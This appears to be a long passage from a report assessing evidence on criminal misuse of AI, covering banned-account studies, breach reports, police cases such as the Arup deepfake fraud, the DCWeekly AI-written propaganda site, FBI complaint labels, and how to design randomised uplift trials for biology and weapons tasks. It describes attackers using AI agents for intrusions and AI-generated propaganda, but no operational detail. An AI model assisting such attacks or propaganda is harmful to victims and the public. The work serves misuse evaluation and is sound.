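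The study covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned over the year, all of which it had gathered enough detail on to classify what the user was doing. It excludes users who escaped Anthropic's notice. The accounts may belong to fewer than 832 people, because some users switch accounts freely.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the user seemed to pose, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose to add these parts rather than multiply them. In a simplified example, each part runs from 0 to 1 and counts equally. If a determined criminal uses the model to build working malware, but there is no sign that the malware has reached a victim, the three parts might be 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Multiplying them gives 0, while averaging them and scaling to 100 gives 60.

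A security team would want to see the 60, because it hopes to catch this person before anyone gets hurt. But the score is a poor measure of harm because it can stay high even when expected harm is zero, for instance because nobody ever launches the attack. Guru and colleagues warn that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI-enabled attackers are moving towards riskier activity, but they accept that better detection may have contributed. It is possible to work out how much better detection would need to be to explain the whole rise. Call accounts rated medium or above "higher-risk". The odds of finding one in the study, meaning the number of higher-risk accounts divided by the number of low-risk ones, are

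observed odds = true odds × (share of higher-risk accounts caught ÷ share of low-risk accounts caught).

The observed ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose by a factor of roughly 2.5, from 33.5/66.5 (about 0.50) to 56.1/43.9 (about 1.28). Even if the true mix of users stayed the same, this entire rise could have occurred because Anthropic became about 2.5 times better at catching higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. For example, it might have caught 20% of both kinds in the first half, then 50% of the higher-risk accounts and still 20% of the low-risk ones in the second.

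This would be a big improvement in detection, but some improvement is likely. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 about halfway through the study period and responded by improving the classifiers that flag hacking. A smaller gain in detection would explain part of the rise, and a real change in users or models would explain the rest. Newer models could also raise scores without any change in users, because the score includes the model's contribution.

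Guru and colleagues support their interpretation by citing a change in what users asked for. Requests to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and requests to automate data theft by 6.2%, while requests to develop tools fell by 12%. A real move towards live intrusions would produce this pattern, but so would classifiers that had become better at detecting them. Anthropic could distinguish between the two explanations by running one unchanged detection method over stored activity from both halves of the year.

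### Verizon's breach report

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes an annual study of data breaches. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) announced the latest edition in May. That edition's analysis of how attackers use AI covers 793 banned Claude users from March 2025 to February 2026, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026). Guru and colleagues confirm that Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of data and then extended the period to 12 months for its own study. Verizon's report also cites Anthropic's reporting from November 2025, as the National Law Review points out. Citing Anthropic and Verizon as two sources on how attackers use AI therefore counts much the same logs twice.

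In the joint analysis, fewer than 1% of the 793 users, or seven at most, were rated high or critical risk. The rise to 56% "medium or higher" in Anthropic's slightly longer study must therefore have come almost entirely from medium ratings.

Verizon also measured how unusual the users' techniques were. The median technique already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware, and under 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up familiar methods. Without AI, someone asking for a common technique could often have found an existing tool instead. The added harm could still be large, however, if AI lets criminals carry out many more familiar attacks.

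The finding that little was new also depends partly on the catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, which lists individual techniques. Guru and colleagues note that it has no entry for an AI agent that links many techniques into one operation with little human help. In their view, this use of AI distinguishes the most dangerous users. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used about 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts rated low risk did.

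Verizon's main dataset of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches covers far more than Claude users. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and Verizon connects this to AI speeding up attacks. But over the same period, according to Munera, organisations went from fully fixing 38% of the flaws on an American government list of actively exploited flaws to fully fixing 26%. Unpatched systems could therefore account for some of the increase even if AI hadn't helped attackers at all.

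### What different companies let outsiders check

A company's other business largely determines which parts of an operation outsiders can verify. Microsoft runs the operating system and the sign-in service that the hotel attackers targeted, so it can observe intrusions directly and publish traces for others to look for. Its CaptiveCrunch report lets outsiders verify a good deal about the intrusions but very little about the use of AI. Anthropic can see in detail how its AI was used, but it sees less of the victims. For the dating apps, it published domains, a network address and app names that anyone can look up, but the evidence of what Claude wrote stayed in its own logs. Google could connect AI use to intrusions because it runs both the Gemini models and a large security business, but readers would have to trust its matching of prompts to intrusions unless a victim or another company confirmed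 it.

OpenAI's view of misuse is similar to Anthropic's, and each company can sometimes corroborate the other. Anthropic found a Kenyan political operation after a tip from OpenAI about users who had returned to OpenAI's platform. Because each company has its own logs, together they provide stronger evidence that the operation used AI than either could alone. This evidence doesn't show that the operation affected Kenyan politics, and Anthropic put it in the lowest category for reach.

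Groups outside the industry can provide a better check. In the Central African case, Anthropic began its review after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting independently confirmed who was involved. The hotel case is harder to judge because Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI worked on it together. If each company stated which findings came from its own data, readers could tell which findings had separate support.

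## What do police, court and crime records show?

Police can seize a suspect's phone, interview accomplices and inspect the damage, so they can confirm things that no AI company sees. Investigators outside the AI industry described both the use of AI and the harm in two American bombings in 2025 and a Hong Kong fraud in 2024.

### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Green Beret, shot himself just before the blast. Six days later the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. OpenAI did not dispute the police account, so the use of AI is well established. The company said ChatGPT had given information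 already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

The harm is also clear, but small. Fortune (2025) reported minor injuries to seven people and virtually no damage to the hotel. According to The Black Vault, a police report published that November gave the number injured as six. The sheriff first thought Livelsberger had probably planned something more destructive, but later said Livelsberger had written that he "didn't intend to hurt anybody else".

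There is much less evidence about what would have happened without ChatGPT. McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer" and said that ChatGPT had helped Livelsberger build the device. But Tucker pointed out in *Green Beret who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used AI* that the authorities did not disclose ChatGPT's answers. As a career special-forces soldier, Livelsberger also probably knew more about weapons than most people, so a chatbot would have had less to add.

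The police may have been able to find out whether Livelsberger acted on ChatGPT's answers or had already made his arrangements. He kept a journal on his phone that recorded some of his preparations, including gun purchases, and investigators could put its entries and his questions to ChatGPT in date order. The November report instead reviewed how the police had responded to the explosion, to prepare them better for the next one, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025). The Department of Defense has classified Livelsberger's manifesto.

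A bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. It killed the suspected bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people, according to Hernandez (2025), *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*. The blast gutted the clinic and damaged buildings on several city blocks. The evidence of AI use comes from the government's case against an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park. TheBlaze, citing the Justice Department, reported that records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researched explosives nearly four months before the attack, three days before Park came to stay with him.

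The case against Park also suggests that AI was not essential. Prosecutors alleged that he supplied chemicals and experimented with them in Bartkus's garage, according to Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*. Federal agents reported finding several recipes for explosives at Park's home. If the allegations are true, Bartkus had a collaborator with both materials and written instructions, so he could have got the same information without the chatbot, though it may still have sped up his early research. No trial tested these allegations, because Park died in federal custody in June 2025.

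### The Arup fraud

The Hong Kong case provides better evidence about whether the fraud would have succeeded without AI. In early 2024, an employee of the British engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Chen and Magramo, writing for CNN that February, reported the account that Hong Kong police gave the press. The employee received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with several people who looked and sounded like colleagues. Police said that all of them were deepfakes, meaning AI-made imitations of real people. The call removed the employee's doubts, and the employee sent the money. Arup later confirmed that it was the victim and that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

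Both the victim and the police therefore report the loss and the use of AI. A written message had failed to convince the employee shortly before, so the employee's change of mind is evidence that the AI made a difference. Most incident records lack this kind of evidence.

The story of the change of mind comes from the employee, who had just lost a great deal of the firm's money and so had a motive to stress how convincing the fakes were. The fraudsters could also have used a human impersonator on the phone or approached a less suspicious colleague. Large frauds of this type are older than deepfakes. Reuters reported in 2016 that FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, had lost about €42 million after someone posed as its chief executive by email. The deepfake call probably explains why this employee paid, but it is less certain that Arup would have kept its money if deepfakes had not existed.

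### Before-and-after comparisons

Unlike a single case, records that cover the same activity over a long period allow a comparison between the time before someone adopted AI and the time after. The simplest estimate of AI's effect is

effect = average after − average before.

This is correct only if the average would have stayed the same without AI. It goes wrong if the activity was already growing, something else changed at about the same time, or people started counting differently. An unusual dip just before the change also makes the effect look too large.

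A comparison group can remove some of these errors. Suppose a fraud gang adopts a chatbot and its monthly victims rise from 100 to 240. Over the same period, a similar gang without a chatbot goes from 100 to 150 because a new payment app has made fraud easier. The increase due to the chatbot is (240 − 100) − (150 − 100), or 90 victims a month instead of 140. This assumes that the first gang would also have gained 50 victims a month without the chatbot.

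Either way, researchers need to know when the offender started using AI, which offenders do not usually disclose. The people behind a Russian-backed propaganda site accidentally revealed when they started.

### DCWeekly

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news site, with invented journalists and routine articles that helped make its false stories look like ordinary news. One false story, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected nearly everything the site had published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

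Until 20 September 2023, the site copied its articles word for word from other outlets. On that date the wording became original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day. One of the first new articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Later articles contained stray text from the model that revealed some of its instructions, such as to favour Republicans and criticise American support for Ukraine.

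After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dropped markedly in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before that. Using the slow months would have given a larger increase.

They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits one trend line to the weeks before a date and another to the weeks after, then measures the jump between them. They found a significant increase, but this method relies most on the weeks closest to the switch, so part of the jump could be output returning to normal after the slowdown. The slowdown affects the 2.4-fold figure less, but new staff or extra money at the same time could also explain that increase, and Wack and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out such changes. They also had no comparison group, because DCWeekly was the only one of the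 operation's outlets that claimed to be American and clearly aimed at American readers.

The content changed too. Before it used AI, the site relied on a few fiercely partisan sources, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. With AI, it could take a mainstream article from Fox News and add the slant it wanted, or translate Russian state media into English. Articles about guns and crime became more common, even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked less than three weeks after the switch to AI.

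Wack and colleagues also report greater diversity of topics, based on a score that rose from 0.29 to 0.45. They calculated the score for each article and averaged the results, so the rise shows that a typical article mixed more topics. The score would not change if a site covered many more subjects but each article covered only one.

The researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults to find out whether quality had fallen as output grew. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, so that a change of subject would not distort the result. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement above the baseline. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility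 were also about the same for both periods.

In the terms Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks, volume uplift was about 2.4 and efficacy uplift was close to 1. A study that tested only persuasiveness would have found no effect of AI on this operation. The efficacy figure is rough, because one unusually good or bad article among ten can shift the average. Not finding a difference also doesn't prove that there is none.

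Harm did not necessarily rise 2.4-fold. Survey participants read the articles because researchers paid them to, whereas real readers had to come across the site first. The study has no figures on how many did so before and after the switch to AI. Most of the extra articles were also background for a smaller number of invented stories, and the site had already filled its pages by copying before it had AI. The study is good evidence that AI helped a real propaganda operation produce more, but it does not show how many more people the operation deceived.

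### The FBI's AI label

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints related to AI. IC3 received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints labelled "AI related" | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
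|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The FBI defines a complaint as "AI related" if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the label depends on what victims write. IC3 analysts review complaints as appropriate and add details such as the type of crime, but the definition does not require anyone to confirm that the criminal used AI.

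Some of the labelled complaints may involve no AI. In January 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American financial regulator, warned the public about fraudsters who promise large profits from AI trading bots. A victim of such a scheme would naturally mention AI when reporting it, even if the bot never existed. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses labelled as AI related, so these complaints could greatly inflate the total.

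Many other victims must have dealt with AI without knowing it. An FBI operation contacts people while a cryptocurrency scam is still under way. Of the 3,780 victims it notified in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed, according to PPC Land, and people who miss a fraud are unlikely to notice whether a chatbot wrote the messages. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The conclusion is plausible, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because it would be just as wide if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

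A little algebra shows how little the 2.2% reveals. Let p be the true share of complaints in which the criminal used AI, s the chance that a victim mentions AI when the criminal used it, and f the chance that a victim mentions AI when the criminal did not. Then

share labelled = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

If victims mention AI in 10% of the cases that involve it, and never by mistake, then criminals used AI in 22% of cases. If victims also mention AI by mistake in 1% of the other cases, the figure falls to about 14%. Every case involved AI if victims mention it in only 2.2% of the cases that involve it and never by mistake. But if they mention it by mistake in 2.2% of the cases that don't involve it, it is possible that none did. Nobody has measured either rate. Investigators could estimate both by examining the evidence in a random sample of complaints with and without the AI label.

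The average loss is also misleading as evidence that AI makes fraud more lucrative. Complaints labelled as AI related have an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 for all complaints, but much of the difference arises because the labelled group includes a large share of investment fraud, where losses are high. Within investment fraud alone, the averages are about $145,000 for labelled complaints and $118,500 for all complaints. Even that proportionally smaller gap need not be an effect of AI, since people who lose more have more reason to look closely at how the criminals fooled them.

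The Consumer Federation of America estimated that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate for all online crime, $148.2 billion, is about 7.1 times the FBI's total, to allow for unreported cases. Multiplying the FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion, so the AI estimate appears to come from the same adjustment. If so, it assumes that victims of AI-related fraud report it as often as victims of other online crime, and it includes every error in how the FBI's cases were labelled as AI-related. beSpacific also describes the $6.3 billion as additional to the $148.2 billion, whereas the FBI's total already includes AI-related losses.

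The FBI did not use the label before 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. A higher number in the next report would be hard to interpret because people are also becoming more likely to suspect AI.

### Twice as many software flaws

Records of software flaws go back many years. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, published by the French technology site Clubic in November 2026, reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

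Attackers exploited about twice as many flaws, because the share they exploited held steady while the total grew. In round numbers, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. If AI had only added 50,000 obscure flaws that attackers ignored, the number exploited would have stayed at 700 and the share would have fallen to 0.7%.

It does not follow that AI caused the extra 700. The number of recorded flaws depends on how hard people look, and many of those using AI to look are defenders. A flaw was in the software before anyone recorded it, so a higher count can mean that defenders are finding problems sooner. The number exploited could have risen for several reasons:

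- Attackers used AI to turn published flaws into working attacks.
- Publication gave attackers more flaws to choose from, and they exploited them with ordinary tools.
- Attackers would have found and used some of the same flaws anyway, but nobody would have recorded them.
- Security companies became better at noticing attacks.

The attackers themselves used AI only in the first case. In the second, AI contributed because defenders used it to find the flaws. The third and fourth might involve no additional attacks. Verizon found that more breaches now begin with a software flaw, which makes it more likely that attacks really have increased.

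The share could also stay steady because two changes cancel out. AI might add many minor flaws to the records, which would lower the share, while also helping attackers exploit the serious ones, which would raise it. Attackers have also had only days or weeks to exploit flaws recorded in November 2026, so the share for 2026 may still rise, which further complicates the comparison.

Even a reliable count of exploited flaws would be a poor measure of harm, because one flaw may let criminals into a single company and another into thousands. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know who found each exploited flaw, whether they used AI, and how the attackers built their attack. They could then take similar flaws exploited with and without AI, and compare how long each attack took to appear and how many organisations it hit.

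### The 80% ransomware claim

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT's business school and the security company Safe Security, examined more than 2,800 incidents and stated in its subtitle that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, publicly objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI. MIT took the paper down in autumn 2025 after his criticism, Claburn reported in The Register. MIT's website then stated that the paper was being updated in response to recent reviews.

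The method could not have supported the headline even if the facts about the groups had been right. The paper attributed about 80% of the attacks in 2024 to groups that used AI, but that does not mean 80% of the attacks involved AI. Suppose ten groups carry out 100 attacks each, and eight of the groups each use AI in five attacks. Those eight groups are responsible for 80% of the attacks, but only 4% involve AI.

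By contrast, only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints in the FBI's figures, or 0.4%, mention AI. This share is no better as an estimate of how often attackers use AI, because a ransomware victim typically finds locked files and a demand for payment, and neither shows how the attacker wrote the code.

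## How should a controlled study of AI misuse be designed?

Records of real crimes seldom show what the offender would have managed without AI. Researchers can study the difference AI makes by giving one group an AI model and a similar group only ordinary tools, then setting both the same safe task. How much they learn about misuse depends on how they design the study.

### A randomised trial, step by step

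*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thorough trials of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that stand in for steps in building a virus. About half could use the internet and leading AI models, while the rest had only the internet.

Participants should resemble the people whose misuse is in question. Hong and colleagues studied novices, so they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Their trial can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

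Researchers must also decide which other tools participants may use, since a comparison group with too few tools makes AI look more useful than it is. Hong and colleagues allowed search engines, online textbooks, videos and forums, but blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries. They also blocked email and messaging to stop participants asking experts for help, although a real offender might do so. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run randomised controlled trials (RCTs) or similar studies of AI. In some studies the comparison group had only basic web search, while in others it could consult human experts. A company deciding whether to release a new model may need a comparison group that uses the models already available.

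Researchers should then randomly assign who gets the AI, so that the more skilled people do not all choose it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, an independent statistician assigned people using a public source of random numbers, so nobody running the trial could influence who was in each group.

Graders should not know which participants had AI, because they might mark those participants' work more generously. Hong and colleagues gave participants code names and mixed samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. Participants will know whether they have AI, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, and this can bias the result in either direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people without AI may lose heart, or may try harder to prove they can manage without it.

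Researchers should register their main outcome and analysis in advance, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best afterwards. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and the statistical plan before they learned who was in which group. They later lowered the yield that counted as success in one task, but they were still blind to the groups, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group. Registering a misuse study publicly can reveal dangerous details, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep the plans for such studies in a secure repository.

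Finally, the study should measure an outcome as close to harm as safety allows. A completed laboratory task is closer than a written plan, which is closer than a score on a biology quiz. Even the outcome that Hong and colleagues measured left out much of what an attacker would have to do, because they supplied the materials and a working laboratory.

A good design can still fail if people in the comparison group secretly use AI. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 25% with it, a fivefold difference. If a fifth of the comparison group cheats, its success rate rises to 9% and the measured difference shrinks to 2.8-fold. Hong and colleagues supplied the computers and blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted occasional AI use in exit surveys. Excluding them did not change any conclusion.

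### Person alone, AI alone, and person with AI

Hong and colleagues used two groups, but Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: a person with ordinary tools, the AI by itself, and a person with the AI. Their uplift ratio, U, is the performance of a person with the AI divided by that of a person with ordinary tools.

The AI-alone condition helps explain the ratio U. In an invented example, 10% of people succeed alone, 40% succeed with AI, and the AI succeeds in 60% of attempts by itself. U is 4, but it would have been 6 if participants had simply copied the model's answers. Participants did worse with the model than it did alone, so the same model might become more dangerous as people learn to use it.

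Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI models working alone often outperformed novices using AI. A study can include an AI-alone condition only for tasks that a model can carry out itself, which rules out most laboratory work.

The ratio of success rates with and without AI is uninformative when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because dividing by zero makes it infinite whether one of 76 AI users succeeds or all 76 do. A trial can't establish that the task is impossible without AI, which would justify treating an infinite ratio as a warning. If none of 76 people succeeds without AI, their true success rate could still be almost 4%. If the true rate with AI is 10%, the true ratio could be as low as 2.6. Reporting the difference between the two success rates, with its margin of error, avoids the problem.

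### How many people does a trial need?

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They combine this with the usual 5% significance test, which wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

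n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 1.645 from the 95% power. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 25% with it, the formula gives 13.0 × 0.235 ÷ 0.04, or about 76 people per group. The last column of the table uses a stricter test, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, 5% test | People per group, 0.5% test |
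|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 76 | 116 |
| 5% | 10% | 715 | 1,090 |
| 20% | 40% | 130 | 198 |
| 1% | 5% | 466 | 711 |

The approximation is rough when successes are rare, so a careful team would recruit somewhat more people. At a 5% baseline, detecting a doubling takes over nine times as many people as detecting a fivefold rise. A trial with 76 people per group would miss a real doubling nearly four times out of five.

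When designing their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of the group without AI succeeded. At that success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A larger pilot study might have revealed how hard the tasks were.

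*Principles and Guidelines* recommends the stricter 0.5% test for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues are more worried about missing a real danger. The stricter test suits scientific claims about AI's effects but is less suitable for decisions about safeguards. It requires about 50% more participants, and a trial that can't recruit them becomes more likely to miss a dangerous model.

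Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, rejected this approach. After a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, they argued that people and tasks vary too much for formal significance tests, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how participants use AI. They noticed, for instance, that an early version of their AI assistant kept telling people to press red buttons that did not exist. Such observations can explain why AI helps or fails, and suggest where a safeguard might work. But they can't show whether a model doubles the chance of success, and a large trial can collect them too.

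### When a trial finds no significant difference

As with the DCWeekly survey experiment, "no significant difference" does not show that there is no effect. Suppose 5 of 100 people succeed with AI and 5 of 100 succeed without it. The measured ratio of success rates is 1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.4, so the trial would not rule out the possibility that AI more than tripled the success rate.

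An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. Before the trial, researchers choose a lower and an upper bound, such as a halving and a doubling of success. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects at or below the lower bound and one to rule out effects at or above the upper bound. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds.

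With 5 successes out of 100 in each group, that interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.8, so the trial fails the test. With 50 successes out of 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, and the trial passes. The upper bound matters most for safety, because a model that makes attackers less successful doesn't add to the risk.

Choosing the bound is partly a judgement about acceptable risk. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold rise as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. A company that adopted this as its upper bound could declare safe a model that quadrupled attackers' success.

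Vaccaro and colleagues also list nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks. Four reported only that the effect was not significant, without giving figures for it, and four did not state how many people took part. Readers of those evaluations can't tell whether the AI made little difference or the study was too small to detect its effect.

### Safe tasks in place of dangerous ones

Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out real attacks, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe but resemble the dangerous task. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose five criteria for a good one, in order of importance:

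1. It is safe even when a novice makes mistakes.
2. Few people can complete it without AI, which leaves room for AI to make a difference.
3. It resembles what the attacker in question would do, with equipment that the attacker could get.
4. It has separate parts, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next.
5. Instruments or clear rules, rather than an observer's opinion, determine success.

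Their own task failed the second criterion, because most volunteers could complete it without AI, though staff had helped those who got stuck. Meeting this criterion can also reduce statistical power. If hardly anyone succeeds without AI, a trial can detect a large rise in the success rate but needs an enormous number of people to detect a doubling.

A study should let participants attempt each part separately. Hong and colleagues let participants start some tasks only after passing earlier ones, so the two groups who reached the later tasks were no longer randomly chosen. For example, AI might have helped weaker participants get that far, which would make AI look less useful in the later tasks than it was.

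A proxy can satisfy all five criteria and still predict the real task badly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as the expertise, tools and time they require, then testing whether results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks. Their main text requires a proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation in those results, but their appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6% of it. Even a proxy that meets the higher standard could leave most of the variation unexplained. Researchers would also have to assume that the relationship holds for the dangerous task, which they can't test directly.

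Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, while Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in completing the core laboratory work. The two studies differed in other ways, but a score on computer-based tasks is clearly a risky substitute for a test of laboratory work. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also pointed out that a study usually covers only one route to an attack, so finding no effect on that route does not rule out an effect on others.

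### Volunteers and real attackers

Trials often rely on students, who made up most of Hong and colleagues' participants. Such trials could underestimate how much AI helps a committed attacker, who might spend months learning to get more out of it. They could also overestimate the effect, because a committed attacker might do much better than a student when neither has AI, which would lower the ratio of success with AI to success without it. Bonuses for success can make volunteers more determined, but Paskov and colleagues note that they also give the comparison group a reason to cheat.

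The results also depend on how skilled participants are with AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before assigning the groups, so that the training could not explain a difference between them. A real attacker may have had far more practice. A trial with untrained users estimates what they can do with AI now, but a company planning a release needs to know what people could do with the model after a year or two of practice. Researchers could estimate this by training some participants for much longer and analysing them separately.

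Attackers may also work in teams. Romero-Severson and colleagues kept their participants apart because they had a lone attacker in mind. A study of teams should assign whole teams at random, since members share what they learn from the AI. This makes the study much more expensive, because 150 people in teams of five produce only 30 independent results, or 15 per group.

Averages can also hide the few people who matter most. Suppose AI turns 1 person in 100 into a capable attacker and does nothing for anyone else. The average success rate rises by one percentage point, and a group of 76 people has a 53% chance of including at least one such person. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest at least 100 AI users when looking for an effect this rare, but that raises the chance to only 63%. Reaching 95% would take about 300 people. Researchers could instead recruit unusually able people, who may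 be more like the few attackers capable of serious harm, but the results would then apply only to people like them.

### Help in creating a plan and help in improving one

Someone with no plan may need different help from someone with a poor one. Amazon researchers and weapons specialists measured the two kinds of help separately in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They call help in writing a plan from scratch "generative uplift" and help in improving an existing plan "revisionist uplift". Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI, and nobody carried any of them out.

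| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writes a plan without AI | Revises it with AI |
| B | Writes a plan without AI | Does not take part |
| C | Writes a plan with AI | Does not take part |

Gupta and colleagues estimated generative uplift by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. They estimated revisionist uplift by comparing group A's revised plans with its original ones. The two measures moved in opposite directions for at least one type of weapon.

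The comparison for revisionist uplift doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a second day. Group A had both, and people often improve a plan when they return to it. A fourth group that revised its plans without AI would show how much of the improvement came from the extra day.

The study's rule for declaring uplift is also strict. AI had to improve the same measure in both comparisons, by at least 10% of the scale each time, and both improvements had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures, which makes significance harder to reach. A model that greatly helped people improve their plans but did not help them write new ones would therefore show no material uplift. Setting the rule in advance prevented the researchers from moving the threshold later, but its strictness makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass.

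### Models that change during the study

AI companies release new models faster than researchers can finish long trials. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group two new models when companies released them in August 2025, near the end of the trial. Zhang and colleagues added one about halfway through, though only 11% of their participants used it. If everyone in the AI group gets a new model at the same time, the comparison with the other group is still fair, but the result averages over several models. If only some people get it, or a company changes a model without announcing it, researchers may not know what they tested. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still preparing its study.

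*Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping the model version fixed during a study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may be out of date by the time people read the result. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using benchmark scores to predict the uplift from newer models, and running new trials when the prediction crosses a threshold. Reliable predictions would require many comparable trials, which do not yet exist.

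### Why the name of the design matters

*Principles and Guidelines* advises against the label "human uplift study". The word "uplift" implies that AI helps, when it might make no difference or make people worse at a task. The label also omits whether researchers assigned people at random and what the comparison group could use. Organisations have also used the word to mean different things. The UK's AI Safety Institute applied it to help for people trying to do harm, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next.

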